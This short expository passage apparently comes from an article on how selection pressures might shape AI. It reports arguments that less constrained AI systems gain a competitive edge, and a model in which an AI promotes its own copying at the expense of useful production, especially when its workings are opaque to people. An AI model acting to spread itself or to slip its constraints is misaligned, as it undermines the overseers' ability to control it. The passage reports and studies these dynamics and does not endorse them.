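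Selection could also act directly on AI systems. Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that less constrained systems may have a competitive advantage, because they can behave responsibly when it is useful and still take profitable actions that constraints would rule out. According to Ao and Wu, Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes (2024) model AI built into machines that copy themselves. In the model, an AI that promotes its own copying can spread at the expense of efficient production, especially when people can't fully see how it works.
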